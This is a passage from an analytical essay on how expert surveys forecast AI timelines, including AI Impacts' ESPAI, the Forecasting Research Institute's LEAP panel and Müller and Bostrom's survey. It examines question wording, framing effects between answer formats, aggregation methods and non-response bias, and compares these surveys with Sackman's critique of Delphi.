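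One expert wrote back to Müller and Bostrom that he or she could not say what a "typical human" was, though they persuaded this person to answer. The complaint was reasonable. A typical human would be a bad surgeon, so the definition makes sense only if it refers to a typical surgeon, and respondents have to work that out themselves.

AI Impacts wrote "every task" where Müller and Bostrom had written "most professions", so respondents did not have to decide how many were enough. But "better than human workers" could mean better than the average worker or the best one, and the date depends on the last task machines master. A respondent who thinks of nursing will probably give a later year than one who thinks of office work, even if they agree about the progress of AI.

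An observer would also have trouble dating HLMI, because AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For the 39 narrower tasks in the same survey, it defined a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents can answer a question based on this definition, but if a laboratory could build something and chose not to, there would be nothing to observe. AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption, so a wrong date could be excused if a war set research back.

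The Forecasting Research Institute did give its LEAP panel a rule for deciding whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which it described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by the standard of 2025, in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

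The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that the panel would reach this agreement before 2100. Assuming it would, the median expert's middle date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a middle date of 2047.

That "if" matters when comparing LEAP's date with the others. If the event has only an 80 per cent chance of happening, the date with a 50 per cent chance overall is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast (0.5 divided by 0.8). On the experts' figures, that date is about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different panelists.

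LEAP's voting rule is close to what Sackman called bootstrap validation, since members of the panel that makes the forecast also decide when it has come true. One clear advantage over HLMI is that anyone can count votes. But the vote shows when panelists agree that a system qualifies, which may be years after it first exists. A panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2035 but thinks colleagues will take ten years to accept it should answer 2045. The panel is due to run for only three years, so unless the institute extends it by decades, there will be nobody to vote in 2050. In practice, panelists have to imagine what people like themselves would conclude. The detailed definition at least limits how far those people could stretch the term.

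Readers may also interpret the result differently. In a footnote to the same post, the institute dated AGI to the first year in which a commercial system exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, and the footnote includes no limit on cost. Someone who quotes the 2050 date from the footnote would attach it to a different event.

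### The cost of precision

The Metaculus questions come closest to Sackman's calendar and stopwatch. They replace judgement about general intelligence with a list of tests, and an observer can check whether a single system has passed them all. But if a system could pass every test and nobody ran them, the question would stay open, so the recorded date would partly depend on when someone ran the tests. Forecasters also have to predict when a system will pass those particular tests, which may not be a good measure of general intelligence.

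Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 show both difficulties. The benchmark is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve, from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general reasoning. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that OpenAI's new flagship model had scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model can keep in view as it plays. The foundation uses its standard harness to compare models from different companies.

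Suppose a survey in early 2026 had asked when an AI system would first score above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The question would have seemed as easy to check as one about the moon landing, but on 3 September 2026 the answer would have been "today" or "not yet" depending on which harness counted, a detail few respondents would have thought to ask about. A better-drafted question could have named the harness, but it still would not have settled whether the model was AGI, which the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming. Much as with the IQ test of 1964, a machine can pass the benchmark and people can still reasonably disagree about what the pass means.

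The best defence of HLMI's breadth is that governments and companies that consult these surveys want to know when machines might replace human labour in general, and no single test measures that. A narrower item would be easier to check but less useful to them. HLMI is worded broadly on purpose, and AI Impacts also asked about the 39 narrower tasks, obtaining around 250 estimates for each. Many of these estimates can be compared with events as they come due. AI Impacts also tested the questions it added in 2023 by interviewing computer science graduate students and others, the kind of check for misreadings that Gordon recommends in his guide to Delphi.

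The defence justifies asking a broad question, but it does not make the answers easier to interpret. A broad question can still be worded precisely. LEAP's definition covers nearly all non-physical work but specifies whom the machine must beat, on what share of the tasks and at what cost. AI Impacts could similarly specify which workers HLMI has to outperform without narrowing it to a benchmark. Until it does, some of the spread in its respondents' dates will come from different readings of the question, and the 2047 figure will combine forecasts of somewhat different events.

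## Wording, answer format and quick answers

A precise question can still get different answers depending on how the organiser asks it, which is called a framing effect. Describing the event more clearly can resolve ambiguity but not a framing effect. In 1964 everyone would have understood a question about the first moon landing to mean the same event. But a panel asked how likely the landing was by 1970 might still have given a different forecast from a panel asked for the year by which it had a 50% chance of happening.

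Weaver, whose review Sackman discussed at length, complained that Delphi's organisers did not check the wording or order of their items. The obvious check is to give each of two versions to a random half of the respondents and compare the answers. Delphi panels were too small for this. With 20 panelists, only ten would see each version, and when their dates range over several decades, the two halves can easily differ by ten years by chance. Sackman wrote that a minor rewording can change an item enormously, but he cited no experiment on Delphi items to support this.

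### Nineteen seconds an item

Sackman suspected that most panelists had no worked-out forecast to report. Delphi organisers rarely recorded how much effort went into the answers, so he timed himself as a panelist in a Bell Canada study of home communication services. The study's director told panelists that the 207 items should take no more than an hour. Sackman took 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds an item, and his average for different groups of questions ranged from 9 to 40 seconds an item. He read as fast as he could understand and wrote down the first answer that came to him. He told the director that he had no confidence in the results.

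He had been slower in two other studies. He averaged about a minute an item when he wrote few comments and two minutes when he justified his answers, so one long form took him almost three hours. Even then, he would look for one decisive factor, fall back on a stereotype if he found none, and turn a rough guess into a figure on the scale. He noticed the same habit in comments by Nanus, Wooten and Borko's panelists. One forecast an early date because the technology more or less existed already, and another answered "never" because the idea seemed utopian.

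This is one person's experience, as Sackman acknowledged, and he was not a neutral panelist. Someone who has worked on home terminals for ten years may need only 19 seconds to write down a considered view, but few people can have one on each of 207 items. Organisers also had a strong reason to keep their forms quick, since panelists dropped out of slow ones. Martino recommended no more than 25 items, which would take 50 minutes at Sackman's slowest pace.

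Speed matters because respondents may not have a forecast ready. Those who have already settled on one should report it in answer to any sensible question, but those who have to make one up on the spot will use whatever is at hand, much of it from the questionnaire, such as the years or percentages in the question, the examples, and the items just before it. A large difference between two formats is therefore a sign that many respondents had no settled forecast.

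Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion*, proposed that people carry a rough probability distribution "in the back of their minds" and pick something near its middle when they have to give one figure. He put factual questions to students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In two experiments, instead of a single figure, he asked for the three values that the true answer had a 25, 50 and 75 per cent chance of falling below. He was surprised that the students had no difficulty with this.

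In the first round of the experiment with a control group, the students who gave three figures were more accurate than the control group on 10 of the 20 questions and less accurate on 8, which is no real difference. But when Dalkey turned each student's figures into a distribution and added the distributions together, the result was on average three times as wide as the spread of single answers. The single dates that panelists gave in many Delphi studies may therefore have made them look surer than they were.

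### Two ways of asking for a date

If Dalkey was right that people have a distribution in the back of their minds, it should not matter which points on it an organiser asks for. ESPAI tests this on AI researchers. AI Impacts asks every timing question in two formats and randomly assigns half the respondents to each format throughout. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the number of years until a milestone has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of having arrived. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that it will arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The time intervals that Gordon and Helmer gave their science panel in 1964 resembled the fixed-years format.

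Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups hold very different views, but they gave very different forecasts. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the 50 per cent date for HLMI was 17 years away (2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away (2057) in the fixed-years group. The fixed-years format also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. The paper's abstract reports that the combined forecast moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is less than the 17-year gap between the formats.

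The difference is already there in the raw answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and listed the median response to each question:

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10, 50 and 90% chance | Fixed years: chance within each period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
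| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 per cent chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30 per cent, and their median reached 50 per cent only at 40 years. For one occupation, retail sales, the median answer from the group given fixed years was a 50 per cent chance by 2043. About 85 per cent of the group given fixed probabilities expected the chance to reach 50 per cent by that year or earlier.

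Nobody has established why the fixed-years format produces later dates. The fixed-probabilities format may produce earlier ones because it assumes the milestone will arrive. A respondent who doubts this still has to name a year for 90 per cent, and the 50 per cent year has to come before that. In the fixed-years format, the same person can give a small percentage for every period. If this is the reason, the formats should differ most among people who doubt that the milestone will ever arrive.

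### How three numbers become a group forecast

AI Impacts cannot average the answers directly, because half of them are years and half are percentages. That is why it averages fitted curves instead. The curves come from the gamma family, whose members differ only in two adjustable numbers. If the respondent gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the years *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the program picks the curve *F* that makes this sum as small as possible:

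(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

The group's probability for any year is the simple average of the individual curves in that year. The published date, 2047 for HLMI, is the year when this average reaches 50 per cent. Dalkey tried a cruder version in 1969, building each student's distribution from two triangles.

Adamczewski criticised the curve fitting because a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit two points exactly but usually not three. The fitting method, which minimises the sum of squares, also treats an error of five percentage points near 99 per cent as no worse than one near 50. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent, which cut the remaining chance from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski judged more than 15 per cent of the fits extremely poor. But when he replaced them with curves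 of his own design that pass through all three points, the group forecast hardly changed.

How the curves are combined matters far more. Suppose half a group is sure that an event will happen in 2080 and the other half is sure that it never will. The average is 50 per cent in every year after 2080, a probability that nobody in the group holds. Adamczewski found a similar split in the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100, with one cluster of respondents near zero and another near certainty. The averaging method that AI Impacts used puts the chance of FAOL at 20 per cent in 2051 but does not put it at 80 per cent until 2843. Using the median respondent's probability in each year gives a steeper curve, because a minority with extreme views no longer flattens it.

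Adamczewski preferred the median because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years, but he rated his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low". Averaging the years gives a useless result because some respondents typed in enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50 per cent chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

### Tasks and occupations

The wording of the milestone makes a larger difference than the answer format. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, while the corresponding dates for FAOL were 2037 and 2116. If an occupation is just a large, complicated task, FAOL should come no later than HLMI, because machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and lists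 the dates from all three surveys. The gap between the 50 per cent dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, so it was not limited to one sample.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They suggest several explanations, and each makes a prediction that AI Impacts could test.

Respondents may think of HLMI and FAOL as different events. An occupation might include things that they do not count as tasks, such as noticing what needs doing. In that case, both forecasts would be reasonable and the gap between them would not be a framing effect. Researchers who saw both questions would then keep their dates far apart and could explain what is left of an occupation once machines do every task. AI Impacts gave the questions to different people, so nobody had to reconcile the two forecasts.

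Grace and colleagues add in their preprint that respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. If so, they should have expected manual jobs to be automated last. AI Impacts asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and the arts, sport and media with 39. Healthcare includes some manual work, such as surgery, but the list as a whole counts against this explanation.

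Some respondents may also have based their FAOL dates on when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. If so, a more prominent instruction should lead them to give earlier dates.

Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues undisrupted, while FAOL respondents could allow for wars and collapses. This may instead explain the difference, but disruption should matter little at first and more as the decades pass, and the gap opens early. Counting from 2023, the FAOL group put a 10 per cent chance about 14 years away, against 4 for HLMI, and a 50 per cent chance 93 years away, against 24. For disruption to more than triple the wait for a 10 per cent chance, respondents would have to expect a great deal of it very soon.

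The questions asked before FAOL are a more promising explanation for the gap between HLMI and FAOL dates. Respondents first forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and forecast a date for it. Someone who has just given 2100 for that occupation cannot consistently give 2050 for FAOL. If this explains the gap, HLMI dates should move later when respondents first have to name and date the hardest task they can think of, and FAOL dates should move earlier when the preliminary questions are removed.

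Thinking through examples does not necessarily make a forecast better. Dalkey had some of his students answer two related questions along with the main one, hoping they would consider more factors. In one experiment, the group's estimates improved between rounds on 9 of 20 questions, compared with 6 of 20 in the control group. In another, they improved on 4 of the 10 questions that had related questions attached and got worse on the other 6. The FAOL date may therefore be less accurate than the HLMI date, even if it reflects more thought.

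The ESPAI data cannot separate these explanations, because the FAOL question differed from the HLMI question in its definition, its assumptions and the questions that came before it. AI Impacts could vary the three independently by using eight versions of the question. Roughly 2,500 people answered about HLMI or FAOL in 2023, enough for about 300 per version.

Most readers see only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. AI Impacts had already done the same in *2022 AI expert survey results*, the post that announced the previous survey. It led with 37 years until HLMI and admitted that this figure was "biasedly not including" the FAOL answers.

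### The extinction question

AI Impacts also varied the wording of its question about human extinction. In 2023 it showed each respondent one of three versions. In the broadest, it asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and 47 per cent of those who saw this version put it at 10 per cent or more. When AI Impacts specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, 51 per cent did. When it limited the broad question to the next 100 years, 41 per cent did.

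Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the question about losing control should have produced lower answers than the broader question about extinction. Instead, its answers were slightly higher. This may be because a specific story can make an outcome easier to imagine, but with 1,321 people answering one version and 661 the other, the four-point gap could also be due to chance.

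The answer format seems to matter more. All respondents also divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. That category should cover at least as much as the extinction questions, yet only 38 per cent of respondents gave it a probability of 10 per cent or more. People may give each outcome a lower probability when they divide 100 per cent among five than when they consider it alone.

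These differences are small compared with the gaps between the dates. The medians for all the extinction questions were 5 or 10 per cent, and Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent. Some changes of wording made no difference. AI Impacts gave half of its respondents a definition of AI safety research with an extra example about biased systems, and this did not affect how much priority they thought the research should have.

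### Three scenarios for 2030

One question in the LEAP panel, which nobody has tested in other versions, described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by the end of 2030. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post of 14 November, Bouchard (2025) objected that respondents had to choose among these three. A panelist who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no suitable option, and readers could not tell how many such panelists there were. A short list can also influence people who have no firm view, since the middle option looks safe whatever it contains.

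A separate error was to read the share of the panel expected to choose a scenario as the probability that the scenario would happen. Like LEAP's AGI question, the item was a metaprediction, a forecast of the panel's own later judgement. A forum writer known as titotal analysed the error and discussed it with the Forecasting Research Institute.

Panelists who expect 25 per cent of the votes to go to the rapid scenario may think there is a one-in-four chance of progress so dramatic that everybody votes for it, or they may be certain that progress will be moderate and that a quarter of their colleagues will call it rapid anyway. The average answer is the same in both cases, but panelists give the rapid scenario a 25 per cent chance only in the first. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the institute revised both its report and the announcement.

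The revision corrected the description of the answers but did not add a fourth option. If panelists' answers to other LEAP questions implied a similar pace of progress, that would be some reassurance, especially if the questions were numerical and so did not limit panelists to three futures. But the same people answered those questions, so agreement would show that they were consistent, and the missing option could still have made a difference. The institute could have measured its effect by offering a fourth scenario to a random half of its experts, about 150 people.

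### Whether averaging removes the effect

AI Impacts deserves credit for running this kind of experiment, which met Weaver's complaint in a way that Delphi's organisers did not. The ESPAI paper shows how far the format moves the dates. The design also lets researchers compare surveys without mixing formats. When Grace and colleagues tested whether the HLMI forecast had moved between 2022 and 2023, they used only the fixed-probabilities answers, and the change was far larger than chance would explain. Even if a format produces dates that are too early in both years, it can still show which way opinion is moving.

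The headline date is harder to defend. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight because it does not know which is more accurate. But an average of two biased figures is right only if the biases cancel out. If both formats produce dates that are too late, the average will be too late as well. Surveying more people would narrow the margin of error around the average but would not reduce the difference between the formats.

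Adamczewski goes further and pools HLMI with FAOL, giving them equal weight. His combined curve reaches 20 per cent by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. He argues that readers will remember a single result whatever the organisers do, so it should include both questions. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends his report, though he has only moderate confidence in pooling the two questions. He also concedes that "purists" might describe expert opinion as "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. He replies that scientists often combine things that are partly alike, and that anyone who refuses to pool HLMI with FAOL should also refuse to pool the two answer formats.

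That is a fair point about consistency, but it is equally a reason to pool neither. The 2073 date falls between the forecasts of groups who answered different questions, and a planner who sees only that date cannot tell that the wording of the milestone moved the forecast by decades. Adamczewski's advice to quote the 20 and 80 per cent dates instead of a single year is an improvement, although his range mixes the respondents' uncertainty with the effects of the questions. Publishing the separate results beside any combined figure would take AI Impacts very little work.

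AI Impacts may eventually have evidence for choosing between the formats, because it also used both to ask about the 39 narrower tasks. As these tasks become feasible, it can check which group of respondents gave more accurate forecasts.

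## Panel selection and the people who do not answer

AI Impacts could measure the effect of its answer formats because it assigned them to respondents at random. But people decide for themselves whether to answer a survey, and the organisers never see the forecasts of those who decline.

A survey's population is the group whose views the organisers want to describe, and its sampling frame is the list they invite people from. The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Non-response bias is the error that results when people who do not answer hold different views from those who do.

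The 2023 edition of ESPAI targeted everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, about 21,800 people. Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 3,270 opened the survey and 2,778 answered at least one question. The published response rate of 15 per cent is based on working addresses, and it would be 13 per cent if it were based on the whole population.

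### Panels of acquaintances

Sackman argued that a director who needs 20 experts is tempted to ask people he knows and then people they recommend, because this is quicker and fewer of them refuse. The resulting panelists are likely to think alike and may share an interest in promoting the subject. Sackman also said that famous names attract other panelists to a study, although younger and more obscure people might work harder on the answers.

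He did not know how many directors had recruited this way. Organisers rarely explained in their Delphi reports how they had found their panelists, so he inferred the practice from the incentives. Gordon and Helmer were more open than most about relying on RAND staff and consultants.

The APA committee's standards required test designers who relied on volunteers to warn readers that the group was not a random sample of any definable population. Sackman pointed out that Delphi directors could publish totals, such as the number of women or of clinicians on a panel, without breaking their promise of anonymity to panelists. He thought the totals mattered because three Delphi researchers, Dalkey, Borko and Bedford, had found that men and women answered differently.

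Delphi's defenders could reply, as Gordon does, that a panel is not supposed to be a sample. If the aim is to collect every relevant argument, 20 people chosen for their knowledge and their differences may do better than 20 drawn at random from a membership list. That is a good reason to choose panelists by hand, but a director who does so cannot present the median as what experts in general believe, and has to make sure the panel includes people who disagree.

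Panel selection was also a problem in Sackman's worst example, in which the consulting firm Arthur D. Little used Delphi to help the US government set a limit on asbestos in workplace air. The proposed limits ranged from 2 to 30 fibres per cubic centimetre. According to a 1973 article by Paul Brodeur in *The New Yorker*, every member of the health panel except Dr Selikoff had worked as a paid consultant to the asbestos industry or accepted its money for research. Selikoff asked why anyone should guess at the effects of asbestos when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown them.

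Sackman learned of the case from a colleague's memo about the article and did not report what limit the panel recommended. The case therefore shows how easily an organiser can stack a panel, but not that this panel's recommendation was wrong. A higher response rate would not have helped, because the problem was who had been invited.

### People who leave

Panels also shrink because many of the people invited do not answer. Martino wrote in 1972 that first-round response rates were typically 50 per cent or less, but he gave no data. Kochman got 19 per cent in a 1968 study, which Sackman cited as a warning against questionnaires that take too long to fill in. Gordon and Helmer got answers from about 55 per cent of the people they approached, slightly above Martino's figure.

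Sackman could find only one piece of research on dropouts, Bedford's, from a Delphi study of home communication services. Those who left had answered fewer items than those who stayed. They were also more critical of the study, doubted that its questions were useful and thought it neglected social and psychological matters. Sackman suspected that critics often leave, while people who trust the procedure or go along with it with minimal effort stay.

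This is one study, and a panelist can dislike a questionnaire without holding unusual views about the future. But if people with unusual forecasts do leave more often, the panel will seem to converge. Suppose that two of the seven panelists in the earlier invented example, those who said 2020 and 2050, had quit, and the other five had kept their answers of 1975, 1980, 1985, 1990 and 2000. The median would fall from 1990 to 1985 and the interquartile range from 40 years to 10, although nobody had changed their mind.

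A Delphi director can check whether dropouts differ from the panelists who stay, because dropouts have already answered the first round. If their forecasts resemble everyone else's, their departure does little harm. The Forecasting Research Institute can make the same comparison for LEAP if panelists tire of the monthly questions and drop out. The comparison isn't possible for people who ignore the first invitation, because they never gave a forecast.

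### What a low response rate proves

A low response rate does not by itself show that a survey is biased. For any yes-or-no question, such as whether a person expects HLMI before 2050, the bias depends on two quantities:

bias = (share who did not answer) × (percentage of "yes" among respondents − percentage of "yes" among non-respondents)

If the people who answer a survey hold the same views as those who don't, a response rate of 15 per cent does not bias the result. If 80 per cent answer but differ from the rest by 30 percentage points, the result is wrong by 6 points. With 15 per cent answering, a difference of only 7 points produces about the same error. A low response rate therefore makes a survey much more sensitive to differences between the two groups, but it is not evidence that the groups differ.

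Grace, ESPAI's leader, argues in *FAQ*, a defence of its methods, that its 15 per cent response rate is typical or high for a survey of this kind. She cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26 per cent and suggested that organisers who invited more than 20,000 people could expect around 10 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues got 4 per cent from AI researchers in a larger survey published in 2025. These comparisons answer the complaint that AI Impacts recruited poorly, but they do not show whether the people who answered are typical, since other surveys with low rates may be biased too.

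The organisers of the AI surveys differed in whom they invited and in how they checked for bias:

| Survey | Whom the organisers invited | Answers and response rate | Evidence about bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 people in four groups | 170, or 31%; between 10% and 65% by group | Personal appeals to 28 people who had not answered |
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at two leading venues | A somewhat higher rate than in 2023 | Same median chance of an extremely bad outcome (5%) as in 2023 |
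| ESPAI 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two venues | 738, or 17% | 73% of those who started finished |
| ESPAI 2023 | All authors at six venues whose addresses AI Impacts could find | 2,778, or 15% | Comparison of 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents; 95% finished |
| ESPAI 2024 | Much the same procedure as in 2023 | Results still to come when Grace wrote *FAQ* | Results still to come |
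| LEAP, from 2025 | Experts and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison | More than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public | Earlier answers of anyone who leaves |

### Four groups and 28 appeals

Müller and Bostrom reported response rates that differed widely between their groups. Of the 111 people who had attended the conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65 per cent answered. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted these conferences for researchers who wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. The rate was 49 per cent among participants in the philosophy conference, which Müller had organised, 29 per cent among the most cited authors and 10 per cent in the Greek association.

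As a result, the people from the general-intelligence conferences made up a fifth of those invited but gave 42 per cent of the answers. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2040. The other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050, but the combined median was also 2040. The conference group also gave the highest average probability that the long-run effect of HLMI would be an existential catastrophe, at 24 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the most cited authors and 6 per cent for the Greek researchers.

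The published average for all respondents is 18 per cent. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would reduce it to about 12 per cent, but would give the Greek association almost half the weight only because it had 250 members. There is no right way to weight Müller and Bostrom's four lists, because together they do not make up any population that a reader might want to know about. The separate results for each group are therefore more useful than the combined average.

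Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely, or a confused idea, would not answer. In their letter to the most cited authors, they asked for a reply "even (or especially)" from those who thought the exercise futile or misguided. They also announced that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, from which recipients could learn a good deal about the organisers' concerns.

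Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part. He wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. His reply is direct evidence that some people stayed away because of their opinions. Respondents could tick "never", and 28 of the 170 did so for a 90 per cent chance of HLMI, but Müller and Bostrom left these answers out when they calculated the median dates. If Dreyfus had ticked "never" for all three probabilities, he would have added to that count without making the median any later.

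Müller and Bostrom picked 28 other non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email for their views. Three answered. The two cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group's median. The philosophy conference participant's 50 per cent date was decades later than that group's median, but earlier than its mean, which a few very late dates had raised. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. The sample also left out the 25 people who had refused twice, who probably included the strongest objectors.

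### How AI Impacts tried to prevent bias

Unlike the letter about Bostrom's book, AI Impacts' 2023 invitation was written to reveal little. It described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Grace and colleagues admit that anyone who looked further could learn more, because the emails gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier editions of the survey.

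Turoff and Martino recommended in the early 1970s that Delphi directors pay their panelists. AI Impacts tested this by offering $50, or an equal gift to charity, to a random 5 per cent of its list and nothing to another 5 per cent. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered the reward to everyone. Payment should reduce bias by attracting people with no strong feelings about the subject. AI Impacts also announced the survey, which took an estimated 16 minutes, in advance and sent at least four reminders.

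Few of those who began the 2023 survey gave up. On average, 96 per cent of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace calculates that even if the least concerned respondents had dropped out or skipped the extinction questions, the median answers to those questions would still have been 5 per cent. She also argues that if people were avoiding the survey because of the extinction questions, many more would have quit on reaching them. That is reasonable, although the $50 payment gave people a reason to finish a survey they disliked. Her argument is also weaker for 2022, when more than a quarter of respondents did not finish.

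Grace and colleagues then compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents by gender, region, citations, employer and the year they began their doctorate. According to the paper's abstract, "most groups responded at similar rates", but some of the differences are not small. People working in industry were only 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66 per cent as common. With an overall response rate of 15 per cent, about 10 per cent of each group answered. The rate was also about 10 per cent for authors with at least 1,000 citations, and about 13 per cent for people in Asia.

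Unequal response rates distort the result only if the groups also hold different opinions. Most of the characteristics that Grace and colleagues checked had no statistically significant connection with forecasts, but region did. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and they made up 39 per cent of those who answered the question. If this group also responded at 84 per cent of the overall rate, its true share would be about 46 per cent. Correcting for this would bring the HLMI date forward by less than a year (7 per cent of 11 years). The correction is rough, but it shows that under-representation of Asia can't have moved the overall forecast much.

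This kind of comparison cannot detect differences of opinion within a group. Suppose half the researchers in industry and half of those in universities think HLMI is near, and 25 per cent of them respond. The rest think the question is silly, and 5 per cent of them respond. The response rate is then 15 per cent in both industry and universities, so the comparison shows no difference. Yet five out of six respondents think HLMI is near, compared with half of all researchers.

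Grace also has some evidence on opinions. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners cannot have been more than a small part of the sample. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median probability of 5 per cent to human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that the 5 per cent figure did not result from worried researchers being more likely to answer the survey.

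It is less informative about the date of HLMI, the question on which Dreyfus and those who agree with him would differ most. The vague invitation did not reveal the questions about extinction, but it clearly asked for forecasts about AI, and people who consider such forecasts worthless may have deleted the invitation. Grace knows of a few people who avoided the survey because of their views. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10 per cent of non-respondents, which she thinks is too high.

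### What 15 per cent can establish

Suppose that 15 per cent of a population answer a survey and half of them expect HLMI before a certain year. These people make up 7.5 per cent of the population. The other 85 per cent have not said what they expect. If none of them expects HLMI by that year, the true share is 7.5 per cent. If all of them do, it is 92.5 per cent. In general, with a response rate *r*, a share *p* among respondents and an unknown share *q* among non-respondents, the share in the population is

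*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*

and *q* can be anything from 0 to 1.

For the 2023 survey, the relevant year is about 2043, because the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. The 85-point range is far wider than the ordinary margin of error, which is about 2.4 points either way for the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question. The confidence interval that Grace and colleagues draw around their forecast covers only this smaller error, and they describe it as concerning the views of respondents.

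The range is always as wide as the share of people who did not answer, so it would be 69 percentage points for Müller and Bostrom and 50 for a Delphi panel with Martino's 50 per cent response rate. The Delphi range is narrower, but it applies only to the people on the director's list.

Assumptions about the missing people narrow the range quickly:

| Assumption about who answered | Share of the population expecting HLMI by the year in question |
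|---|---|
| None | 7.5 to 92.5% |
| People on one side were at most three times as likely to answer as those on the other | 25 to 75% |
| People on one side were at most one and a half times as likely to answer | 40 to 60% |
| One in ten non-respondents refused because they expect HLMI later, and the rest resemble respondents | About 46% |
| Non-respondents hold the same views as respondents | 50% |

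The assumed factor of one and a half is roughly the ratio between the overall response rate and the rate among industry researchers. If opinion affected people's willingness to answer about as much as working in industry did, the survey would still be a fair guide. The fourth assumption, that the informal poll Grace mentions is accurate, moves the result by only four points, which supports her view that such refusals matter little.

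The first row is too pessimistic to use as an estimate, since nobody seriously believes that all 85 per cent hold the same opinion. Choosing among the other rows is a matter of judgement that the survey data cannot settle.

AI Impacts could learn more about its non-respondents by picking 300 of them at random and offering each a much larger reward to answer only the HLMI question. If 60 per cent answered, and they represented the other non-respondents who could be persuaded in this way, the share of the population with unknown views would fall from 85 to 34 per cent. Müller and Bostrom tried a similar follow-up on a smaller scale and got answers from three of 28 people. AI Impacts would need a far higher response rate for this to work.

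Some conclusions need no assumptions about the people who did not answer. Grace says that one reason for the survey was the common belief that nobody working in AI worried about human extinction. Across the three versions of the extinction question in 2023, more than 1,200 researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, which disproves that belief.

### An interest in the answer

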